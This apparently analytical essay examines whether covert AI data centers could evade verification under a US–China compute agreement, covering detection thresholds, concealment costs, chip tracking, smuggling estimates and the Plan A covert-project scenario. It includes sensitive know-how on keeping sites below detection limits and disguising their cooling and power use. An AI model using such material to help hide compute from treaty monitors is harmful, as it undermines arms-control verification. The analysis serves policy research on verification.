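Orbit is a worse place to hide a data center, because governments and amateur observers track satellites and publish their paths. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, and that slow links between satellites will probably limit early systems to running models that are already trained.

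## How small must a site be to escape detection?

Published research suggests that satellites can identify a data center of about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide it. That figure comes from a single small test. A 10 MW site can power the equivalent of roughly 10,000 H100 chips, and the amount of computing it can support grows every year. No public test shows that outsiders can reliably find a hidden data center, even at 100 MW.

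### Four sizes of site

Koopmanschap and Barten considered sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100e. For the three smaller sizes, they worked out what cooling equipment a site would need and how many ordinary American buildings have the same equipment. For 100,000 H100e, they extrapolated from the larger sites in Epoch AI's catalog.

| Site | Likely cooling equipment | How common it is on American commercial buildings | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
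|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e (100 MW) | Dozens of chillers, or many large cooling towers | Rare outside heavy industry and other data centers | No estimate |
| 10,000 H100e (10 MW) | Cooling towers on the ground, or a large plant of water-cooled chillers | Towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² and 43% of larger ones | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers in 3% of buildings, which have 19% of the floor space | At most 30,000 |
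| 100 H100e (0.1 MW) | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of buildings, with 58% of the floor space | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Sites become much harder to detect as they shrink from 10 MW to 1 MW. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW, and they look out of place beside a small data hall. At 1 MW, a site may need only one air-cooled chiller, which hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices also have. At 0.1 MW, it needs only ordinary air conditioning, so an analyst has nothing distinctive to look for.

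The drop between 10 MW and 1 MW is probably less sharp than this suggests. A 10 MW site could look more like a hospital if it used six or seven air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. A chiller next to a small shed would also be unusual, for the same reason as a cooling tower next to a small data hall. If 3 percent of buildings have chillers and those buildings contain 19 percent of the floor space, they are about six times the average size. The owner could avoid this problem by using a bigger building.

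Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A steady 1 MW load could belong to a cold store or a telephone exchange, and millions of American businesses are about the right size to draw 0.1 MW. Small sites also leave fewer records because they employ fewer people and attract less publicity. Epoch AI told 404 Media that some data centers will be so obscure that no news story, rumor or database mentions them.

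Koopmanschap and Barten also rate how well each method works with and without deliberate concealment. If a site is not concealed, they consider satellites effective at 10,000 H100e but not at 1,000, where aircraft still help somewhat. If it is concealed, they rate satellites, aircraft and power monitoring as only partly effective at 100,000 H100e and ineffective at 10,000. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the larger ones would be hard to hide. The ratings with concealment matter more for a treaty, because a state that leaves a site off the register has a strong reason to disguise it.

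### Where the 10 MW figure comes from

The 10 MW figure comes from software that the researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to recognize data centers in images. In his test, the software found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller sites (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). At least one of the smallest was a university cluster.

No site in the test was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so 10 MW is only a convenient round number for the software's detection limit. The real limit could be 4 or 9 MW, or above 10 MW if the smallest site the software found was much larger than that.

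Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites above 10 MW, which determines how much a perfect score means. If the software misses a fraction m of such sites, its chance of finding all n of them is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves reasonably plausible:

| Sites above 10 MW, all found | The true miss rate could still be as high as |
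|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

The four misses are even weaker evidence, because software that finds 53 percent of small sites would still miss all four about 5 percent of the time.

Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how often the software flagged buildings that weren't data centers. A program that labeled every large building a data center would have found every site above 10 MW too. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can tell whether the software would be useful for searching a country.

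The sites in the test weren't hidden, either. Owners who don't mind publicity leave their cooling equipment in the open, so the result is little evidence of whether searchers could detect a cluster inside a smelter or a mine. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge most of this. They say one study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not to establish the smallest detectable site. They also think searchers could find smaller sites with more effort.

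Other published limits are hard to compare with this one because they measure different things. The Federation of American Scientists designed its imagery guide for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch AI warns that its catalog misses many sites under 100 MW. Both depend heavily on leads about where to look. Clymer tested an easier task, recognizing a data center in a picture of it, so his lower limit is unsurprising.

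### One site among 100,000 buildings

Even software that rarely makes mistakes would produce many false alarms if it searched a whole country. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings large enough to hold a 10 MW cluster, and one of them does. If image software flags 90 percent of real sites (its sensitivity) and 1 percent of other buildings (its false-alarm rate), it would produce about 1,000 false alarms. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has published measured rates for this kind of search.

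The software would flag about 1,000 innocent buildings, and it would probably flag the real site too. The chance that any particular flagged building is the real one is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09%

That is about 1 in 1,100. Inspectors limited to 18 visits a year, as under New START, would take about 28 years on average to reach the site, assuming it was on the list.

The searcher then obtains the electricity records for the flagged buildings and keeps those with a heavy load overnight. Suppose this check is as accurate as the software and its errors are independent of the software's. It would clear 99 percent of the innocent buildings, leaving 10. Both checks would flag the real site 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). When they did, inspectors would need about six visits on average to reach it, taking four months.

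Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining methods in this way and call satellite images and power records independent. That seems too optimistic, because the software and the power check would often misclassify the same buildings. A cold store, like an ordinary data center, has large cooling units and runs all night. The table shows the effect of increasing this overlap.

| Share of the software's false alarms that also pass the power check | Innocent buildings left | Chance that a given candidate is the site | Average time to reach it at 18 visits a year |
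|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 10 | 7.5% | 4 months |
| 10% | 100 | 0.8% | Nearly 3 years |
| 50% | 500 | 0.16% | 14 years |
| 100% (power check adds nothing) | 1,000 | 0.08% | 28 years |

The best second check is therefore one that can distinguish a data center from a cold store. Delivery traffic might do this better than power records, since a cold store without trucks would be unusual.

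A searcher who would rather waste visits than miss the site could investigate every building that either check flagged. If the two checks missed sites for unrelated reasons, this would catch 99 percent of sites and produce about 2,000 false alarms. But a mine can both hide a cluster's cooling equipment from the camera and provide a plausible explanation for its power use. If both checks missed the same sites, the combined search would still catch only 90 percent.

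Concealment hurts detection most by lowering sensitivity. If it cut each check's sensitivity from 90 to 30 percent, both checks would flag a hidden site only 9 percent of the time, while the 10 innocent buildings would stay on the list. Inspectors would probably visit all 10 and find nothing.

That result would be hard to interpret. If the other parties had thought there was a 50 percent chance of a hidden site, a clean search with 81 percent sensitivity should lower their estimate to 16 percent, but one with 9 percent sensitivity should lower it only to 48 percent.

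A weak search might still deter some cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses a model from cryptography in which the cheater wants above all to remain hidden. In that model, a state has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for exposure is greater than the gain. If the chance of detection is 81 percent, the penalty only has to be about 1.2 times what the state hopes to gain. If the chance is 9 percent, it has to be about 11 times as large, which would be hard to achieve with sanctions if the gain is a lead in AI.

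### How much computing fits under 10 MW?

A satellite can detect cooling equipment but not computing speed, so the size of the smallest detectable site is best measured in megawatts. The number of H100 equivalents (H100e) that a given amount of power can run depends on the chips. The table uses IT power and Epoch AI's estimates for particular sites, and includes Epoch's figure for Nvidia's H100 servers for comparison.

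| Hardware | kW per H100e | H100e on 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger campus | 2.1 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia H100 servers | 1.3 | 7,700 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 1.2 | 8,400 |
| Meta Eagle Mountain | 0.88 | 11,400 |
| Stargate UAE, planned | about 0.5 | 20,000 |
| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 0.44 | 23,000 |

How much computing a state can hide depends heavily on its chips. If a searcher could find every site above 10 MW, a state with Huawei's chips could hide clusters of up to about 4,800 H100e, while one with Google's 2028 mix of chips could hide nearly five times as much. More efficient chips also make a cluster of a given computing capacity easier to hide because it uses less power.

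If performance per watt keeps growing by a factor of 1.34 a year, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100e today would hold 43,000 in five years and 100,000 in a little under eight. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take less than two years on 43,000 H100e, compared with eight years on 10,000.

Pilz and colleagues attribute the past gains almost entirely to more efficient chips. A state cut off from new chips by an agreement would therefore gain very little, because its old chips would still use as much power as before. The amount of computing it could fit in a site of a given power would depend on how efficient its chips were when the agreement took effect, and each year of delay in the agreement would raise that amount by about a third.

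Software makes the problem worse even with old chips. Koopmanschap and Barten warn of better algorithms and of training over slow connections, which could let developers spread a run across many small sites or even consumer graphics cards. Their analysis excludes those cards.

### Track the chips or search for the buildings?

Scher and Thiergart would rather keep track of chips from the start than rely on finding the buildings later. They give four reasons:

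- Better ways of training across several sites will let many small data centers work as one.
- Secret data centers may be difficult to detect.
- Chips are closer to what an agreement is meant to control, since a building matters only for the computing inside it.
- A few companies make nearly all the chips, so the supply chain is easier to monitor than a country's buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten's account of that supply chain supports the last point. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to the memory. If monitors couldn't account for new chips, governments could stop production at a handful of factories, but they couldn't shut down every warehouse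 that might hold a data center.

Chip tracking starts with owners reporting how many chips they have. Inspectors visit the data centers to check the count, and cameras then monitor whether the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start immediately if states let them in.

A more technical proposal uses the chips themselves to help prove where they are. Servers in known places send a chip a message and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip can't be more than 200 kilometers away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the owner extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place, so the method needs chips that resist tampering. It could work with new chips, or with older ones fitted with an extra processor.

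However, this method would only show inspectors that a hidden chip had stopped responding. They would still have to find the building.

Chip records already have gaps, which is the main objection to relying on them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI couldn't trace 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of them to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Some of those other owners are known small companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

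Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, these public sources miss more than half of the smuggled computing power.

Estimates of China's total computing capacity vary even more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about 2.8 million H100e, including computing that Chinese companies use abroad through the cloud, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If China declared 2.8 million H100e and hid another 10,000, its declaration would be short by less than 0.4 percent. No current estimate of the total is nearly precise enough to reveal a gap that small.

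Inspectors could detect much smaller gaps by using serial numbers. If Nvidia's records showed that a company had bought 10,000 chips that weren't in the register, inspectors could ask the company where they were, however large the national total. This wouldn't help much with smuggled chips, because the last accurate record may be of a sale to a front company that no longer exists. It would also require China to give inspectors access to its own chipmakers' records.

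I think Scher and Thiergart are right to put chip tracking first, especially for hardware made after an agreement begins. They also want monitors to watch data centers, because chip records can't account for every chip sold earlier. Good records would also narrow the search for buildings. If they showed that at most 50,000 H100e were missing, searchers could stop looking for larger clusters and concentrate on places that could hold 50,000 or fewer.

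Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for hidden sites the weakest part of verification, but they don't recommend putting most research effort into it because progress may be easier elsewhere.

### How much computing could China hide under Plan A?

*Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, gives the most specific public estimate of what chip records would miss. In it, the United States and China agree to limit AI development, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them all into data centers that both sides can audit.

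In a supplement on covert projects, the team estimates how much computing power China could divert if it began a year before the deal. It assumes that China is competent at hiding the chips and the United States at carrying out the plan's policies. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and the 80 percent range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. If that is the right total, the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, with a median of 1.5 million (0.75 percent of the total). Even the low end is twenty times the largest cluster that *A Narrow Path* would allow.

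The estimate starts with chips that go missing, so it doesn't depend on how small a building satellites can recognize. It covers only what China could divert without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The United States might still have strong suspicions, which could be enough for a challenge inspection. The amount China could hide without arousing any suspicion should be smaller.

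Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a simpler version, in which the two governments track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 percent is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it's better read as a bad case than as the team's central estimate. The blog's author also wrote some of the plan's text, so the post isn't an independent check. The similar figure of about 99 percent in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview, is the share of AI computing in large data centers that their owners could declare, not the share they would declare.

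The median of 1.5 million H100e doesn't account for the chance of finding the project after the deal begins. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e. The team thinks the United States would very likely discover a project of that size eventually. It is more confident about 2040, by which time it expects new technology such as lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing their secrets. Reliable lie detectors don't exist yet, so that part of the forecast deserves less weight.

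The size of the whole project matters here as well as the size of each site. At between 0.44 and 0.88 kW each, 500,000 H100e would draw 220 to 440 MW. To keep every site at 10,000 H100e, China would need 50 of them. Suppose each had only a 9 percent chance of discovery, the figure from the concealed site in the search example. The chance that searchers would find at least one is:

1 − 0.91⁵⁰ ≈ 99%

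The sites would also need people, and if about 150 at each knew the address, 7,500 people could reveal a site's location. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of talking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 53 percent. At 1 in 1,000, it would be over 99.9 percent.

These figures are probably too high, because they assume that each site is detected or missed independently of the others. Fifty clusters in fifty old mines might all escape notice for the same reason. Finding one wouldn't necessarily reveal the other 49, although inspectors would learn what sort of place to search next. Still, a state can't assume that a large program is safe from detection just because each of its sites is small.

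In a follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) writes that many members of the scenario's team, which includes him, had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. He thinks further work could significantly improve the analysis. The estimated range, which already spans a factor of 14, could therefore change quite a lot.

### What intelligence agencies might add

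All these limits come from public research, and the real ones could be lower because governments don't reveal how sharp their thermal cameras are, which utilities they have hacked or whom they have recruited. Koopmanschap and Barten say the smallest site that agencies could find by combining every method is hard to estimate from public information, and nobody outside government can say whether it is 10 MW or 1 MW.

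A state planning to cheat also doesn't know how small a site must be to escape detection, so it would have to leave a safety margin, perhaps by building smaller sites than it wanted or spending more on concealment. This uncertainty could deter some cheating even if secret detection methods were no better than public ones.

Evidence from secret methods is harder to use in a dispute. An agency that found a site by intercepting a guard's phone calls might not want to show its evidence to the other parties, who might not support an inspection without it. The agency could instead point a commercial satellite at the site and present the picture. This would work for a 10 MW site with suspicious chillers outside, but not for a site with 100 H100e, where the picture would show only an ordinary air conditioner.

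## What does concealment cost in money, time and computing power?

Hiding a 100 MW data center might add about $3.7 billion to the $4.4 billion it would otherwise cost to build. A large state could afford that, but it would have more trouble replacing the computing power it gave up, because a covert project has to stay small and, if monitors track new chips, keep using old ones.

### A ledger for 100 MW

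A site with 100 MW of IT power can run about 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a large AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for everything else, from land to chillers. At that rate, an unconcealed 100 MW site would need $3.0 billion for hardware and $1.4 billion for the rest. The hardware figure looks about right, since Pilz and colleagues estimate that the 200,000 chips at xAI's Colossus cost $7 billion, or $3.5 billion per 100,000.

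Three more figures come from *The Compute Coalition* by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They modeled an open 100 MW data center in ten countries and valued the American one at about $10 billion over its life. They also calculated how much of that value the owner would lose through delays or higher prices. The model is meant to compare countries and doesn't include the cost of secrecy, so the premiums below are assumptions.

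| Item | Open site | Extra if hidden | Basis for the extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | $3.0 billion | None | Assumes normal prices |
| Building, cooling, electrical equipment | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion | Assumes that hiding doubles the cost |
| Electricity | Normal price | $0.44 billion | Assumes double the price; loss from Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| On-site turbines | Normal price | $0.17 billion | Assumes double the price; loss from Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
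| Delay | None | $0.55 billion | Assumes one year; loss from Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Spare servers | Few | $0.6 billion | Assumes 20% extra |
| Lower use of the chips | Busy 70% of the time | $0.5 billion | Assumes 60%, with extra chips to make up the difference |
| Staff | About 50 people | Almost none | Assumes half as many people on twice the pay |
| Total | $4.4 billion to build | About $3.7 billion | |

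The total is rough, partly because it adds losses in value to ordinary purchases.

At the failure rates IBM has reported, a site that repaired nothing would lose 21 to 46 percent of its servers in a year, so a 20 percent reserve of spare servers would last a year at best. The entry for lower use may be too pessimistic, though, because the Carnegie model's 70 percent is an average between training, which keeps chips almost fully busy, and serving customers, which keeps them less busy. A covert site that only trained models could exceed 70 percent if it had enough technicians.

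Fifty people at $150,000 each would cost $7.5 million a year, which is a small expense for a state. Having fewer technicians costs more because machines sit idle, and the table already counts that cost under spares and lower use.

The table leaves out income. An open 100 MW site with current Nvidia chips would earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reached full capacity, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A covert site can't sell computing to the public without drawing attention, so the state would have to pay the full cost, about $7.5 billion excluding normal electricity costs.

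### Would an expensive building deter a state?

Concealment probably would not make a data center prohibitively expensive, because the chips cost much more than the building. Doubling the price of the building raises the cost of the whole site by 32 percent, and the building would have to cost more than three times its normal price before the extra expense equaled the price of the hardware. If hardware makes up 80 percent of the cost, as Bank of America estimates in research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, doubling the rest adds only 20 percent.

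The shell makes up an even smaller share of the cost over a longer period. In the Carnegie model, owners replace their chips every four years. Over twelve years, the owner of an open site would buy three sets of chips, for about $9 billion at today's prices, while using the same $1.4 billion shell.

China has put more than $150 billion into its AI supply chain since 2014. One hidden site at $7.5 billion would cost about 5 percent of that. Five sites, with a combined 500,000 H100e, would cost about a quarter, a serious expense but one that a government could afford if it thought its security depended on them.

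A premium on the chips would cost more. If the state had to buy them from smugglers at 50 percent above the normal price, it would pay an extra $1.5 billion, which is more than the whole assumed cost of a more expensive building.

### What a year's delay costs

Most of the $550 million loss from a year's delay comes from discounting, which means counting money as worth less the later it arrives. The Carnegie model discounts at about 6 percent a year after inflation. If a site is worth $10 billion and everything happens a year later, its value today falls to:

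$10 billion ÷ 1.06 ≈ $9.43 billion

That is a loss of $570 million, close to the model's own result. Even three months costs $178 million.

The one-year delay is a guess. Digging a new cavern might take two years before anyone installed a server, but a covert site in an old factory with its own turbines might open sooner than an ordinary commercial one, especially if the government granted its own permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American site with its own power plant starts operating 18 months after the announcement or the start of construction, compared with 30 months for one that waits for a grid connection.

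For a state that wants capability more than income, how far the site falls behind the largest data center is a better measure of delay than the site's discounted value. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it grows 3.3-fold in a year, so if a site opened a year late, the ratio of the record to the site's capacity would be 3.3 times what it would have been had the site opened on time.

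Pilz and colleagues found that the computing performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year. Owners used 1.6 times as many chips each year, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. A covert project would struggle to match either increase, because adding chips makes the site easier to find and monitors would be watching the factories that make the faster ones. If the project could neither add chips nor upgrade them for three years while open projects kept up the trend, their computing power would grow about 16-fold relative to its own.

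Keeping old chips would also lower a hidden site's recorded costs, but the site would fall behind an open one in computing power. Suppose the open site stayed at 100 MW and replaced its chips every four years, and performance per watt kept growing by a factor of 1.34 a year. The second set would be 3.2 times as fast as the first, and the third 10 times as fast. Over twelve years, the hidden site's owner would spend $6 billion less on hardware by keeping the first set, but the open site would do almost five times as much computing, even if none of the old chips broke.

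### One training run, open and hidden

The size of a training run is:

Operations = chips × speed × share of rated speed achieved × days × 86,400 seconds

For the open 100 MW site running for 100 days at 40 percent of its rated speed, that gives:

100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶

The 40 percent here is the useful arithmetic a busy chip does as a share of the rate on its data sheet, which is a different measure from the 70 percent in the ledger. For the hidden sites, the table lowers it by a seventh, to 34 percent, in proportion to the ledger's fall from 70 to 60 percent. The first row uses Epoch AI's projection for the largest training run in late 2027.

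| Setting | H100e | Share of rated speed | Operations in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest open run | 2,500,000 | 40% | 8.5 × 10²⁷ | 12 days |
| Open 100 MW site | 100,000 | 40% | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 10 months |
| Same site, hidden | 100,000 | 34% | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 11 months |
| Hidden 10 MW site | 10,000 | 34% | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 9 years |

Running the same site less efficiently reduces its computing power by only 15 percent. Shrinking it to 10 MW to avoid detection cuts it by a further 90 percent. Both hidden sites are far smaller than the leading data centers. According to Quartz (2026), five data centers of at least 1 GW were due to open in 2026.

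Developers also need chips for experiments, which leaves fewer for training. If testing one idea takes 1,000 H100e for a week and a developer gives half its chips to such tests, the owner of the 2.5 million H100e could test 1,250 ideas a week. The hidden 100 MW site could test 50, and the 10 MW site could test five. The main training run at both sites would then take twice as long as in the table.

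A small hidden site is more valuable under a strict agreement, because the agreement limits the size of rivals' training runs. If companies can keep training openly at the largest scale, a hidden 100 MW site would need eight years to match one of their runs. But the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Under that rule, even the 10 MW site would have used 29 times the legal maximum after 100 days, and its owner would be well ahead of anyone who obeyed. This comparison does not show how much computing would bring a decisive advantage.

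### Which losses can money make good?

A state can pay for thicker walls, expensive fuel and spare servers. It can make up for the drop from 40 to 34 percent by running 18 percent more chips, if it can get them. It can also avoid some of the delay by building before the agreement begins, but that means spending billions on a site it might never need to hide.

Money helps much less with the limit on size. Splitting a 100 MW site into ten smaller ones would probably slow training and give inspectors more chances to find one. A higher budget also won't secure more chips if monitors account for every chip that leaves the factories. Money could still buy smuggled chips, though the supply would presumably shrink as the accounting improved.

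A state that hides its project also loses benefits of working in the open that money can't replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that better models bring customers and revenue, and give developers better tools for building the next model. A covert project would have the tools, but no customers to pay for the next site or reveal its model's weaknesses. It also couldn't advertise for researchers.

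### The covert project in Plan A

Plan A gives the most detailed public account of the penalty for concealment. In its scenario, the covert project has 500,000 H100 equivalents. That is 1/400 of the world total of about 200 million, or 1/200 of the half used for AI research and development.

A reader commenting on *AI 2040*, the post announcing AI Futures Project's scenario, asked why the covert project takes so long to reach superintelligence. In the scenario, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, about a year before the open race would have produced superintelligence. The reader understood that the covert project would need until about 2044, so it would take about 14 years to do one year of work. The team replied that computing power is a key driver of AI progress and that the covert project has far less of it than a typical project.

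Comparing the covert project with one company is more useful than comparing it with the world. In a comment on *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, a review of the scenario and its critics, one of the scenario's creators estimated that a covert project would have about 30 times less computing than the leading AI companies had before the deal. If the project had 500,000 H100e, each of those companies would have had about 15 million. If progress slowed in proportion to computing, one year of a leading company's work would take the project 30 years. The scenario's estimate of 14 years seems to be based on the assumption that the project can make up part of the shortage in other ways, such as by using published research.

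By the estimates of the team that designed the plan, cheating is a smaller danger than the failure of the deal itself. The team puts the chance that such a project would match top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10 percent, and the chance that the deal will have collapsed or badly weakened by then at about 50 percent.

### Better algorithms, leaks and reinvention

This all assumes that advanced AI will keep needing a great deal of computing. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that models that now require a city-sized data center might eventually be trained on a university department's hardware. If the computing needed for a given level of capability halved every year, a 30-fold shortage would disappear in about five years, or in ten if it halved every two years. Better algorithms wouldn't help a covert project overtake rivals that had the same algorithms and more chips. But in Plan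 A, the open projects stop at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, which gives the covert project time to catch up.

Plan A might speed up a covert project's progress, because it requires AI companies to publish their research, which the project could read for free. To limit this, the team wants open projects to advance mainly by adding computing power, which can't leak as ideas can. It also expects companies to invest less in new algorithms if they have to share them. Some advances are also hard to copy, such as large collections of training exercises or methods that work only on very big clusters. All this would probably slow the leaks, but a commenter reports that a member of the team conceded on a podcast that holding algorithms back would depend mainly on regulation, not publication.

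A covert team could also reinvent methods that open companies are barred from using, or find better ones. One critic of AI Futures Project thinks researchers will probably discover a learning method so efficient that it needs only modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centers much less useful. AI Futures Project replied to a similar objection that such leaps have rarely come from projects with much less computing power than the leaders, and that people have long tried and failed to build brain-like AI. This is decent evidence about human researchers but weaker evidence about the 2030s, when AI systems would be doing much of the research. However, the covert project would have to rely mostly on its own AI systems, because monitors would be watching how people used the legal ones.

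Hidden computing power also shrinks with time. Chips wear out, officials change their minds, and a buy-back program could lead somebody to sell. If the covert project in Plan A could not repair or replace anything, between 23,000 and 150,000 of its 500,000 H100e would still work after five years at IBM's failure rates. Better algorithms might still outweigh that loss. If they halved the computing needed for a given task every year, the surviving chips could do between 1.5 and 10 times as much useful work as the whole cluster did at the start. If each halving took two years, they could do between a quarter and 1.7 times as much.
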